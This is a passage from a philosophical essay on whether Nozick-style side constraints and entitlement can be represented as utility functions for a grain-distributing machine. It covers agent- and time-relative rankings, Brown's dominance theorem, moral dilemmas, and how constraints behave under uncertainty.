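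According to Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), Nozick's side constraints forbid an act whatever end it serves, even the end of committing fewer such acts oneself. Only the time-relative count gives this result, so only it matches entitlement in both cases.

These counts treat the prohibition as absolute, but finite weights can represent exceptions. If the machine's own violation has weight 10 and anyone else's has weight 1, it may not seize Ana's unit to stop five thefts, but it may to stop ten and must to stop eleven. Portmore now favours a graded priority for the present. He thinks one ought to prefer committing a murder now if it is the only way to prevent, say, dozens of future murders of one's own or hundreds by other people. Weights of 200 for a present murder, 8 for a later one of one's own and 1 for somebody else's would fit these rough figures. Nozick left open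 whether side constraints give way in a catastrophe, and so whether entitlement needs such a threshold.

### Value relative to an evaluator

Once the machine counts only its own violations, its ranking differs from a bystander's, which Sen's evaluator-relative approach allows. According to Hammerton, Sen's 1982 proposal was the first form of consequentialism in which the correct ranking depends on the evaluator's position. The assumption that the correct ranking is the same for everyone had lasted much longer than several other utilitarian assumptions about value, which Moore had rejected by 1903. Hammerton suggests that it may have lasted because everyday moral talk seems to contain no precedent for rankings that depend on the evaluator.

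An outcome being morally worse *relative to* someone is different from its being worse *for* her, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a murderer will kill Azra and another innocent person unless Azra kills somebody else. Killing may be better for Azra, because she survives, but the outcome can still be morally worse relative to her, because she is the killer in it.

Hammerton's account allows a different ranking for each agent but gives only one verdict on each act, because the verdict depends on the ranking for whoever performs the act. An agent-relative ranking therefore doesn't make right and wrong a matter of opinion. A neighbour may rank the history with one seizure above the history with five thefts, but she must still agree that the machine ought not to seize the grain.

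We can make sense of this by saying that an outcome is valuable if it is fitting to desire it. Which desires are fitting plausibly depends on who has them. If either my mother or an equally worthy stranger will drown, it is fitting for me to prefer that my mother survives, while somebody who knows neither has no reason to prefer either outcome.

The usual argument for giving an agent's own violations extra weight is that she is specially responsible for her own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who breaks a promise should therefore blame herself more harshly than if she had let two other people break theirs. If that is right, it provides the independent reason that the coherentist procedure requires for preferring the outcome in which she keeps her promise.

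This defence supports counting the machine's own violations separately from the raiders', but it doesn't support the time-relative count, because the three units that the faulty machine seizes tomorrow are as much its own doing as the one it would seize today. A defender could appeal instead to a parallel that Derek Parfit drew between "I" and "now". Whoever deliberates asks "What should I do now?", and Parfit concluded that a theory should treat persons and times alike. Hammerton is unconvinced, because the argument would extend to "here". A ranking that varied with the evaluator's location would be very hard to believe. The argument about Ana supports the time-relative count better. Her claim against losing a unit today is equally strong whether the violations that loss would prevent are the raiders' or the machine's.

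It may seem odd that every agent has a different function, and a new one each day. But all of these functions can share one formula:

u(H, i, t) = −(the number of violations that agent i commits at time t in history H).

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recommends thinking about agent-relative theories this way. He attaches value to what he calls centred propositions, which distinguish times and people within a world as well as one world from another. He argues that a separate value for each agent would miss that such theories require the same thing of everyone. Brown illustrates the point with a race in which both runners want to win, although different results would satisfy them. The same formula applies to everyone, but its input must now specify who is choosing and when, as well as the history.

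Some philosophers would not call the result consequentialism, though the label does not affect the verdicts. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), Kieran Setiya's definition requires that the consequences a person should prefer not depend on who that person is.

### Can everyone share one ranking?

Other philosophers have tried to capture side constraints without a separate ranking for each agent. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, starts with a bystander who sees someone about to kill one person to save two others from being killed. He suggests that she should want the killer to stop, even though she knows more people will die. Setiya argues similarly, and *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) quotes his principle that if you should not harm one person in a way that benefits others, you should not want anyone else to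 do so either.

Dougherty therefore proposes that everyone should aim to ensure that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others. He also describes a matching ranking, on which a killing that prevents two others makes the outcome worse than those two would have. In the grain case, an ordinary theft could lower the score by 1, and a seizure that prevents n thefts could lower it by n + 1. Seizing Ana's unit then scores −6 and doing nothing scores −5, for the machine, Ana and the neighbour alike. Dougherty thinks a shared aim is attractive because it would unite people in a moral community, and because nobody could accuse the agent of caring only about avoiding wrongdoing herself.

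The same scoring could extend to violations that the agent herself would commit later. In the case of the faulty update, seizing one unit today would score −4 and refraining −3, so the machine would refrain without a new ranking each day. However, the utility would then depend on which seizures prevent others, so the builder would need a causal model as well as a record of events.

Dougherty offers the ranking of killings as a counterexample to a textbook distinction and doesn't believe it himself, though he says that it isn't "off the wall". The main problem is that the ranking matches a constraint on killing only when a killing would prevent others. Hammerton imagines that I can ensure either that I don't kill someone out of revenge or that you don't, but not both. Neither killing would prevent any others, so the shared aim gives me no reason to put my own restraint first, but a constraint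 on killing requires me to do so. The grain version has the same problem. If the machine must either take a unit for no good purpose or let a raider take one, both histories score −1, and the ranking permits the machine to steal.

Hammerton also considers a repair in which everyone shares the aim that each agent ensures she herself doesn't kill. That would explain why I should give restraining myself priority over restraining you. But it gives me no reason to put my own restraint first if I could instead ensure that you restrain yourself.

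The one-for-one case shows why a single ranking has difficulty. Suppose that in one history you commit a violation and I don't, and in another I commit one and you don't. If each of us could face a choice between these histories, I should choose the one in which I am innocent, and you should choose the one in which you are. Brown uses a pair like this to show that no single ranking of worlds can give both verdicts. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, points out that an agent-neutral theory must apply the same ranking to everyone.

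Portmore further objects that even Setiya suggests each of us ought to prefer that somebody else, rather than oneself, breaks a promise. Cox and Hammerton, in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), also argue that Setiya's account misses features of constraints. The agent-neutral rankings give the right verdict in the raid, but matching side constraints exactly seems to require agent-relative ones.

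### Does the machine need a new utility every day?

A builder with only one machine to program can accept agent-relativity, since the machine needs only its own ranking, but time-relativity is more awkward. In *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that no stable utility over world-histories can represent a rigid ban on lying. At time t₁ the agent needs a function that puts infinite weight on lying at t₁, and at t₂ it needs a different one that puts infinite weight on lying at t₂. The phrase "lying now" hides this change because the wording is the same both times.

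Another participant asked why the weight on t₁ must be removed once t₁ is over. If the agent didn't lie then, leaving the weight in place makes no practical difference. The objector agreed, setting aside exotic possibilities such as time travel, but thought that weight on the future was the greater problem. If lying at t₂ already has infinite weight at t₁, the function may permit a lie at t₁ to avoid one at t₂.

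The reply in the thread was to give minus infinity to every history in which the agent ever lies. An agent with this utility won't lie now to avoid lying later, because the first lie already makes the utility minus infinity. This works as long as the agent can avoid lying altogether, but the faulty machine will commit either one violation today or three tomorrow. Both histories get minus infinity, so they tie, and the machine may seize Ana's grain.

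The same participant noticed that such a rule also requires the builder to define "I" before counting violations. If the faulty update changes the machine so much that tomorrow's system counts as a different agent, the three later seizures are no longer the machine's own. Even a ranking that counts all of the machine's own violations equally would then favor refraining today.

### Weights that shrink every day

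The exchange about the past suggests a better reply. Past violations don't affect the comparison, because they are the same whatever the machine does next. The ranking only needs to always give a violation now more weight than all the later violations it could prevent.

Suppose first that a violation today lowers utility by 100 and each later one lowers it by 1. Today the faulty machine compares −100 with −3 and refrains. But if the function stays the same and the machine faces the same kind of choice tomorrow, it would compare −1 with −3 and seize a unit.

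Moving the 100 forward every morning would fix this, but it would give the machine a new utility each day, as predicted in the objection. The machine's plans would also conflict with its later choices. On Monday, the penalty is 1 for one seizure on Tuesday and 3 for three on Wednesday, so the machine has a reason to arrange for the seizure on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the penalties are 100 and 3, so it has a reason to refuse.

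The weight should therefore fall at every step. The following derivation is new here and does not come from the philosophers or the forum discussion. Number the periods t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. Let nₜ be the number of violations the machine commits in period t, and let m be the largest number it can commit in any one period. Define

U(H) = −(n₀w₀ + n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …), where wₜ = (1/(m + 2))ᵗ.

The worst that can happen after period t is that the machine commits m violations in every later period. Summing the geometric series gives the cost:

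m(wₜ₊₁ + wₜ₊₂ + …) = wₜ × m/(m + 1).

This is always less than wₜ, the penalty for one violation in period t. So preventing any number of later violations cannot justify an extra one in period t.

If the machine can seize at most three units a day, m is 3 and the weights are 1, 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on. Seizing one unit on day 0 lowers utility by 1, which is more than the 0.6 from seizing three on day 1 or the 0.75 from seizing three every day from day 1 on. Seizing one unit on day 1 lowers utility by 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 from seizing three every day from day 2 on. Whatever happened on day 0 changes the utility of every option on day 1 by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. The machine therefore refrains from seizing on both days, using the same utility function throughout.

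The formula is the standard discounted sum from reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for each violation and a discount factor of 1/(m + 2), or 0.2 in the example. A more usual factor such as 0.99 would fail, because three seizures tomorrow would total −2.97 and the machine would commit one seizure today, at −1, to prevent them.

The declining weights give the same verdicts as the time-relative count whenever the options differ in how many violations the machine commits now. When the options tie, the verdicts can differ. Suppose the machine could report its fault today without taking anything from anyone. The time-relative count gives silence and reporting the same score, so it permits either. The declining weights require the report, because it prevents violations tomorrow. This may be an improvement, but it adds a duty that a pure side constraint doesn't contain. An exact match requires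 changing the time-relative ranking to settle ties by tomorrow's violations, then by those of the day after, and so on.

The same method won't remove the reference to the agent. The machine's acts today are fixed by tomorrow, but two agents' acts can both still be open at the same moment.

The function is very hard to believe as a judgment about which histories are better. It ranks a history with a single seizure on day 0 below one in which the machine seizes three units every day after day 0. A seizure on day 10 lowers a history's utility only about a ten-millionth as much as one on day 0, although the victim loses just as much grain. Someone who uses the Footian procedure can accept this, because the numbers only have to give the right verdict at each choice. On the coherentist procedure, the numbers are supposed to reflect what one ought to prefer, and nobody ought to prefer the history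 of daily seizures.

The shrinking weights also affect the machine's other goals. Suppose a useful delivery of grain is worth 0.001 whenever it happens. By day 5 a violation lowers the utility by only 0.00032, so the machine would rob Ana to make one delivery. To prevent this, the value of deliveries has to shrink at the same rate. Multiplying each period's benefit by wₜ is enough if the benefit before multiplying stays between 0 and some limit below 1/(m + 2), which is 0.2 in the example. But then a delivery tomorrow is worth a fifth as much as one today, and a delivery in a week is worth 1/78,125 as much. The machine would neglect next week's food supply for a trivial gain this afternoon. One could score violations and deliveries separately and compare violations first, but the utility would no longer be a single number.

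Finally, the method depends on choices about measurement that have nothing to do with justice. If a period lasts a day, the machine will seize one unit in the morning to avoid seizing three in the afternoon, since all four seizures have the same weight. Each period must therefore be short enough to contain only one choice. The limit m must also be right. If an upgrade lets the machine seize ten units a day while the weights are still based on a limit of three, ten seizures tomorrow have a total weight of 2, which is more than one seizure today, so the machine will seize one unit today to prevent them.

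## Checking whether such a ranking exists

The shrinking weights took some work to find, and in another case a builder might search for a ranking that doesn't exist. Brown proved that a single complete ranking of possible worlds reproduces a theory's verdicts if and only if the verdicts meet three conditions. A builder can check these conditions without proposing a ranking.

### Three conditions on verdicts

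Brown assumes that each act open to an agent would bring about one particular world, so choosing an act amounts to choosing a world. A choice situation is a pair ⟨i, A⟩, where i is an agent and A is a finite, non-empty set of worlds she must choose from. A theory's verdicts form a rightness function R, which picks out a subset Rᵢ(A) of A for each choice situation. The worlds in Rᵢ(A) are right, meaning that i may choose them, and the other worlds in A are wrong.

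A ranking is a relation ≤ on all possible worlds, where x ≤ y means that y is at least as good as x. It has to be reflexive (x ≤ x), transitive (if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z) and complete (for any two worlds, x ≤ y or y ≤ x). R *maximizes* the ranking if Rᵢ(A) always contains exactly those worlds in A that are at least as good as every world in A. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if its R maximizes exactly one complete ranking, which happens just when all of these hold:

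- **Agent neutrality**: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any agents i and j.
- **No moral dilemmas**: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- **Dominance**: suppose x and y are both in A and both in B. If x is right in A and y is wrong in A, then y is wrong in B.

Dominance is the least intuitive of these. If Ben may leave Ana's grain alone but may not take it, dominance implies that he may not take it in any other choice where he could leave it alone, whatever other options he has.

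### The proof

Suppose first that R maximizes a complete ranking. Everyone uses the same ranking, so agent neutrality holds. A finite set always has a top-ranked member, so there are no dilemmas. And if x is right and y is wrong in A, then x ranks strictly above y, so y can't be top-ranked in any set that contains x.

For the other direction, we construct the ranking from choices between two worlds. Agent neutrality lets us use any agent's verdicts. Let x ≤ y whenever y is right in a choice between only x and y.

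1. *The ranking is complete.* At least one member of every pair is right, because there are no dilemmas.
2. *It is transitive.* Suppose x ≤ y and y ≤ z, but not x ≤ z. Then z is wrong against x alone, so x is right there, and by dominance z is also wrong in the three-way choice between x, y and z. If y were right in the three-way choice, z would be wrong against y alone, which contradicts y ≤ z. So y is wrong too. If x were right, y would be wrong against x alone, which contradicts x ≤ y. All three worlds are therefore wrong, and that is a dilemma, which the second condition excludes.
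3. *It gives the right verdicts in larger sets.* Suppose x is right in A. If x were wrong against some y in A, then y would be right in that pair, and dominance would make x wrong in A. So x is at least as good as everything in A. Now suppose x is wrong in A. Some y in A is right, so dominance makes x wrong against y alone, and x isn't at the top.

At most one such ranking can exist. If two rankings differ, then for some x and y, one has x ≤ y and the other doesn't. In a choice between x and y, choosing y is right under the first ranking and wrong under the second.

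The proof also provides a method, which starts by collecting the theory's comparison of every pair of histories. If there are finitely many histories, one can set each history's utility to the number of histories that rank strictly below it.

### The past is no obstacle, but agents are

Entitlement's dependence on the past violates none of the conditions, because Brown's worlds are already whole histories. Leaving the 2 units with Ben is right after a gift and wrong after a theft. The first choice is between two histories that contain a gift and the second is between two that contain a theft, so the choices have no histories in common, and a ranking can order each pair either way.

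Side constraints violate agent neutrality, as we saw from the pair of histories in which either you or I commit the only violation. The usual reply is to make the ranking agent-relative. Brown represents this as a single ranking of centred worlds, which are pairs of a world and an individual. Each agent then picks the available world that ranks highest when centred on her.

Brown answers that a ranking of centred worlds is never unique. Nobody can choose between a world centred on Ana and a world centred on Ben, because Ana can't choose to be Ben. We could rank all of Ana's centred worlds above all of Ben's, or all of them below, without changing any verdict. So if R maximizes one such ranking, it maximizes many. This matters to Brown because he uses "the good" to name the one thing everyone ought to maximize, and here many things would fit that description.

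The objection has little force for a builder, who needs only one function that works. Adding 100 to each of Ana's scores does not change what anyone ought to do.

Brown also concedes that his model may be unfair to the other side. It treats every combination of an agent and a set of worlds as a choice situation, although nobody could choose never to have existed. If we allow only worlds that the agent could choose, two agents may never have a world in common, and agent neutrality then excludes nothing. For instance, a history in which the machine has the controls is not one in which the neighbour has them, so a single ranking could favour the machine's restraint among histories of the first kind and the neighbour's among histories of the second.

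However, restricting the choices to realistic ones also weakens the theorem. A theory can then pass the test and still have no ranking, because the proof relies on verdicts about every pair and every triple. Suppose the machine could only face the choices {x, y}, {y, z} and {z, x}, and that the right options are x, y and z respectively. These verdicts meet all three conditions, with dominance holding trivially because no two worlds appear together in more than one set. But a ranking would have to place x above y, y above z, and z above x, which is impossible.

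### One unit promised to two people

Suppose the machine has one spare unit of grain and has validly promised to deliver it by evening to Ana and, separately, to Ben. Neither promise transfers title in the meantime, since a transfer to Ana would have left nothing to promise Ben. The machine can deliver to Ana, to Ben or to nobody. If the theory forbids every breach of a valid promise, all three options are wrong and no complete ranking can reproduce the verdicts.

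Such a conflict need not be a dilemma. Sayre-McCord, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013), distinguishes genuine dilemmas from cases where the agent merely doesn't know what is right and from cases where every option violates some obligation. If the machine promised Ana first and earlier promises take priority, delivering to her is right even though it breaks an obligation to Ben. Nozick left the details of his principles open, so a builder could add such a priority rule. Entitlement would then pose no dilemma here, though the rule would need its own defence.

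Suikkanen (2020), in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, discusses a similar case. David, who is forgetful, has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5 pm. One can describe his situation as a prohibition dilemma, in which nothing he can do is permissible, or as an obligation dilemma, in which he must do each of two things but can't do both. Brown's condition excludes prohibition dilemmas.

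Dreier would blame the theory, since his claim about counterparts covers only *plausible* theories and he thinks those with prohibition dilemmas are implausible. He finds it hard to see why two acts being unranked should mean that neither ought to be done. As Suikkanen points out, this is an objection to dilemmas in general and has little to do with translating them. Baumann remarks in *Going Algorithmic* that consequentializers mostly use "plausible" to set aside structural features such as dilemmas, and that their thesis becomes uninteresting if too many theories count as implausible.

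Another response is to give up completeness. Suppose that delivering to Ana is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as delivering to Ben. Then neither act is at least as good as every alternative, and if permissibility requires that, both are wrong. Brown thinks an act is permissible if no alternative is better. In support, he imagines promising a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain, second to none, and then showing her Salisbury Cathedral. She later learns that the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge, but that Stonehenge isn't more impressive either. She has no complaint, because no sight is more impressive than the one she saw. A finite set of options always contains an act that no alternative is better than, even when the ranking is incomplete, so the dilemma disappears. The machine may deliver to either person, but it may not deliver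 to nobody if that is worse than both.

This argument doesn't rule out cyclic rankings. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, notes that if a ranking is cyclic, every act has a better alternative and is therefore wrong. He later argued, in *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010), that all moral theories can be consequentialized. In the grain case, delivering to Ana might outrank delivering to Ben, which outranks delivering to nobody, which outranks delivering to Ana. This ranking gives the required verdicts, but its last comparison places two broken promises above one. No utility function can represent the cycle, because the utility of delivering to Ana would have to be greater than itself. A cycle also needs at least three options. If the machine's hatch has to open onto either Ana's store or Ben's, there are only two, and each delivery would have to be better than the other.

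Suikkanen examined five ways of getting dilemmas out of a ranking. The table applies them to the promised unit.

| Change to the theory | Why every option is wrong | Where the change goes astray |
|---|---|---|
| Some outcomes are unranked, and a right act must be at least as good as every alternative | The two deliveries are unranked | If keeping promises and avoiding harm are never comparable, it is a dilemma whether to meet a friend as promised when a demon will give her 20 years of agony for it |
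| A right act needs a good enough outcome | A broken promise is never good enough | Releasing a button breaks Timothy's arm and holding it kills five billion people, yet both are wrong |
| A right act must come first in two rankings | No option is best both for Ana and for Ben | Buying one firm's soap is worse for its rival, so shopping is a dilemma |
| The ranking depends on which act the agent actually performs | Whichever delivery the machine makes, the other becomes better | One explanation is that acts can change who exists and what they want, but these deliveries don't |
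| Impossible acts count as options | Giving the same unit to both people would be better | Something impossible would nearly always be better, so nearly every choice is a dilemma |

One can adjust each method until it yields only the dilemmas people recognize. For instance, the values of promises and of avoiding harm could be incomparable only within a certain range. But Suikkanen sees little support for these adjustments apart from the dilemmas they are meant to produce. If theories with the same verdicts are really one theory, and nothing else establishes that the dilemmas are genuine, he takes this lack of support as some reason to doubt the dilemmas. If the dilemmas have independent support, that support extends to the adjustments, but then the ranking offers no new way to check the dilemmas. He also shows that two rankings combine into a single incomplete one, on which x is at least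 as good as y only if both rankings agree that it is. The method with two rankings therefore depends on the standard of permissibility that Brown rejects.

*Why Impossible Options Are Better* (Talbot 2020) defends the last method in the table and argues that the alternatives are inadequate. Talbot also thinks that formal ethics should cover degrees of wrongness and contrary-to-duty obligations, which concern what to do given that one will violate a duty. A rightness function can't express either. It marks all three of the machine's options as wrong, although delivering to nobody breaks two promises and delivering to Ana breaks only one. Suppose instead that the impossible double delivery scores 0, a single delivery −1 and no delivery −2. Everything the machine can do is then worse than the best option on the list, but a single delivery is less wrong than none. Peterson's later work also gives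 up strict right and wrong. A review of *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a theory with an incomplete ranking on which rightness comes in degrees.

The difficulty is deciding which impossible acts to count. Suikkanen considers counting them only when the agent is to blame for the impossibility. That suits a machine that carelessly promised the same unit to two people, but not Sophie's choice, in which somebody else forces a mother to decide which of her children will die. A machine that picks the highest-scoring act it can perform will deliver to one person whether or not the impossible option is counted. Counting it affects only whether that delivery is considered wrong.

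### When permissions depend on the alternatives

A satisficing theory requires only an outcome that is good enough, not the best one. In Brown's example, an act is right if its outcome contains at least 80% as much well-being as the outcome of every alternative.

| World | Well-being | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | right | right |
| w₂ | 80 | wrong | right |
| w₃ | 120 | right | not available |
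| w₄ | 60 | not available | wrong |

The standard is 0.8 × 120 = 96 in the first choice and 0.8 × 100 = 80 in the second. Dominance fails because w₁ is right and w₂ is wrong in the first choice, yet w₂ is right in the second, where w₁ is still available. A utility that reproduced these verdicts would have to assign the same number to w₁ and w₃, and the same number to w₁ and w₂. Then w₂ and w₃ would tie, but w₂ is wrong when w₃ is available.

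An incomplete ranking does better. One can rank a world below another only when it has less than 0.8 times as much well-being, and permit any act that no alternative outranks. But Brown points out that more than one ranking of this sort gives the same verdicts, because two worlds with equal well-being could count either as equally good or as unranked. Similarly, the entitlement theory implies only that Ana may keep her grain or give it away, which doesn't settle whether *Stay* and *Gift* are equally good or unranked, but a utility function has to treat them as equally good.

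A strict entitlement theory satisfies dominance. If an act is wrong exactly when it takes something without the owner's consent, then a history in which Ben robs Ana contains a wrong whatever else he could have done. A theory with exceptions can violate dominance. Suppose the machine may take grain without consent only if there is no other way to save a life, and that it has no duty to save anyone. A stranger is starving, and the machine can either take one of Ana's units for him or let him starve. Both are permissible. If Ben then offers to sell a unit, taking Ana's becomes wrong, while letting the stranger starve remains permissible. By dominance, taking should have been wrong in the original choice too, so no single ranking of these histories gives the right verdicts in both choices.

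Philosophers have used dual rankings for similar permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism, which permits an act unless some alternative is better both overall and for people other than the agent. If you have a severe headache and a stranger has a mild one, you may take your last aspirin or give it away, because taking it is better overall and giving it away is better for others. Brown uses the theory as another counterexample to dominance. Suppose Ana can bring about (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), where the first number is her own well-being and the second is Ben's. The option (1, 0) is wrong because (1, 1) is better both overall and for Ben, while (0, 1) is permissible. But if (1, 1) is unavailable, both of the other options are permissible.

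The same structure works for the case of the starving stranger. One ranking can count 2 for saving his life and −1 for taking grain without consent, and the other can count only the taking.

| Option | Life and taking | Taking only |
|---|---|---|
| buy Ben's unit | 2 | 0 |
| take Ana's unit | 1 | −1 |
| let the stranger starve | 0 | 0 |

When no one will sell, taking beats letting the stranger starve on one ranking and loses to it on the other, so both are permissible. When Ben is willing to sell, buying beats taking on both rankings, so taking is wrong. Buying beats letting the stranger starve on only one ranking, so the machine still has no duty to save him. The verdicts are all correct, but they come from two numbers and a rule for combining them, which is not a utility function.

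Self/other utilitarianism would not permit Ana to keep her grain when Ben would benefit more from it. Schefflerian utilitarianism, another dual ranking, gives the agent's own well-being ten times the weight of anyone else's in one ranking and leaves it out of the other. This would let Ana favour herself up to a point, but the entitlement theory lets her keep the grain even if it would do Ben a hundred times as much good, so no fixed multiplier is large enough. Giving *Stay* and *Gift* the same utility, whatever their effects on welfare, captures her permission without a second ranking.

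One can also save the single ranking by including context in the descriptions of the options. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. The medium piece is acceptable if there is a larger one on the plate, but not if the only other piece is smaller. One could treat "the medium piece when a larger one was available" as a separate option. Dietrich and List warn that if each option's description includes the entire context, no option ever occurs in two contexts, and representing the verdicts becomes trivial.

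Whole histories already include that context. A history in which the machine robs Ana while Ben is offering to sell grain differs from one in which it robs her when nobody has grain for sale, so the first can have utility 0 and the second utility 1. Dominance rules this out only because Brown's choice situations may combine any worlds, including a world with no seller and one in which the machine buys from Ben. If each history contains one realistic choice, and its record lists what the machine could have done as well as what it did, a builder can give 1 to every permissible history and 0 to every wrong one. Dilemmas are then the only obstacle. In the case of the promised unit, all three histories would get 0, so the utility would permit the machine to break both promises.

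## Choosing numbers when title is uncertain

Scoring permissible histories 1 and wrongful ones 0 is enough for a machine that knows which history each of its acts would lead to. A real machine seldom knows this. It may think a sack of grain is probably Ben's but could be Ana's, so that a single act might lead to either of two histories. The usual way to compare such acts is by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This sum depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order.

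### The same order, different choices

Suppose a theory requires the machine to take nothing from Ana if it can, and otherwise to take one of her units rather than all six. Utilities of 0, −1 and −2 for the three histories give the right choice whenever the machine knows what each act leads to, and so do 0, −1 and −10. Now suppose the hatch on Ana's store jams. Freeing it will certainly tip one of her units into Ben's store. Leaving it has a 70% chance of tipping nothing and a 30% chance of tipping all six.

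| Utilities | Free the hatch | Leave it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2 | −1 | −0.6 | leave it |
| 0, −1, −10 | −1 | −3 | free it |

Utilities are ordinal if only their order means anything, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them do too. Even cardinal utilities have no fixed zero or scale, because adding 5 to all of them or doubling them changes no choice. Martin Smith writes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that everything else about them is fixed if the agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms. Those preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose losing nothing has utility 0 and losing one unit has utility −1. If losing all six units has utility −2, then losing one for certain is exactly as bad as a 50% chance of losing all six. If losing all six has utility −10, then losing one for certain is as bad as a 10% chance of losing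 all six.

Nozick's definition of entitlement doesn't settle which of these is right. Counting units puts −6 at the bottom, but it assumes that taking six units is six times as wrong as taking one. Schroeder describes side constraints as binary, separating forbidden acts from permitted ones without distinguishing among the forbidden ones. On that view both takings should score −1, and leaving the hatch loses only 0.3. Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) makes the general point that moral theories underdetermine their representations in decision theory, so a builder who has matched every verdict under certainty still has to choose the numbers.

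### A penalty that no benefit can outweigh

Take a sack with a torn label. The machine's records make it 97% likely that the sack is Ben's, and Ben wants it sent to a hungry neighbour. Otherwise it is Ana's, and she hasn't agreed. Sending the sack brings a benefit b whoever owns it, and leaving it scores 0. If taking Ana's grain carries a penalty k, the expected utility of sending the sack is

b − 0.03k.

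The strictest choice is to make k infinite. The expected utility of sending the sack is then minus infinity, even if the grain would save a thousand lives. This seems to be what an absolute right requires, but it rules out far more than theft. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any act has some chance of falling under almost any interesting description. For example, whatever I do today might break a promise I have forgotten making.

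Leaving the sack is also risky, because there may be a tiny chance that it belongs to the neighbour, who has asked for it back. If withholding it from her also counts as a violation, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, and a machine that maximizes expected utility may choose either. A penalty meant to forbid every risk of theft therefore permits them all. Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite disutility, the three drugs have the same expected utility, although the doctor clearly ought to give the last.

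Lee-Stronach's remedy is a utility with more than one dimension. For the grain, one number could be the expected number of takings and another the expected benefit, with the benefit used only to break ties. This lexical priority ranks the drugs correctly. But exact ties are rare, and if sending the sack is even a billionth more likely to violate a right than leaving it, the machine must leave it, however great the neighbour's need.

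Strict priority also conflicts with continuity, an axiom behind ordinary utilities. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. Here the best outcome is feeding the neighbour with Ben's grain, the middle one is leaving the sack, and the worst is taking Ana's grain. Continuity therefore implies that some risk of taking Ana's grain is worth running to feed the neighbour, which strict priority denies. Martin Smith doesn't find it obvious that a sound set of values must satisfy the axiom, since many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however small the risk. But anyone who rejects the axiom has to give up the finite, single-number utility that most of decision theory uses.

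### A finite penalty and the price of a right

With a finite penalty, sending the sack is better once the benefit b exceeds 0.03k, or 3 if k is 100. Huemer recommends weighing reasons this way. If a reason has weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when it applies with probability p. He thinks this allows rights to be so important that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

However, the same k also applies when title is certain. The machine will take a sack that it knows to be Ana's for any benefit above 100. Raising k to 10,000 protects her better, but then the machine won't send the doubtful sack for a benefit of less than 300. The expected penalty at 3% doubt is always 3% of the penalty for a certain theft, so the builder can't adjust one without the other. k is also an odd sort of price, because the builder, rather than Ana, decides what her grain is worth to her,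 and she receives no payment.

A maximizing machine also has no discretion, because it must send the sack once b exceeds 0.03k. *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* argues that when an act that would ordinarily wrong someone is justified as the lesser evil, it is often permissible but not required. With a finite penalty, sending the sack is optional only when b exactly equals 0.03k.

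One can keep the numbers finite and still rule out certain theft by limiting the total benefit. Suppose the first delivery of the day is worth 10, and each further one is worth 80% as much as the one before. Their total value stays below 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50, however many there are. A risk p of theft is justified only if the expected penalty pk is smaller than the benefit, so with k = 100, no number of deliveries justifies a risk of 50% or more, including a certain theft.

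But the answer now depends on whether the machine evaluates deliveries one at a time or as a sequence. If it considers each doubtful sack separately, every delivery is worth 10 and costs 3, so it never stops. Yet twenty such deliveries are worth about 49 and cost 60, which is worse than making none. Lee-Stronach reports that this approach, which he developed with Lazar, needs a principled account of whether to judge single acts or sequences of acts. A utility over whole histories settles the question in favour of sequences. The machine then makes six deliveries and stops, because the seventh is worth only 2.6. But this gives less value to feeding the seventh neighbour than the first, though both are equally hungry. Martin Smith objects to the approach in general because it values different people's well-being differently in this way.

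### Jackson and Smith's argument

Perhaps the machine should ignore small risks of violating a right and refuse to take large ones. The cut-off has to apply to an act's total risk. With a 1% cut-off for each possibility, the machine could split the 3% chance that the sack is Ana's into six cases, each below 1%, for the six days she might have left it there, and ignore them all. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar raises this objection to rules that ignore improbable states of the world.

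So suppose the machine must not run a total risk above 5%, and may weigh benefits in the usual way below that. It may send the torn sack. Now a second sack turns up with the same 3% chance of being taken from its owner, independently of the first. The machine may send that one too. But the chance that at least one of the two deliveries takes something without consent is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591,

or 5.91%, so it may not send both.

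In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) used this kind of case to argue against absolute prohibitions in general. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. If it is absolutely forbidden to kill an innocent person intentionally, how likely must his innocence be before the prohibition applies?

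As Lee-Stronach sets out the argument, there are three obvious answers. The prohibition could apply whenever there is any chance of a violation, but then it forbids practically everything. It could apply only when a violation is certain, but then it permits practically anything, including a machine taking a sack it was 99% sure was Ana's. Or it could apply when the probability of a violation passes some threshold, but this leads to conflicting instructions. If each sack would save a life, the machine ought to send each of them, yet it ought not to send both. Jackson and Smith consider this an especially implausible kind of dilemma and conjecture that absolutist theories can't give adequate guidance under uncertainty.

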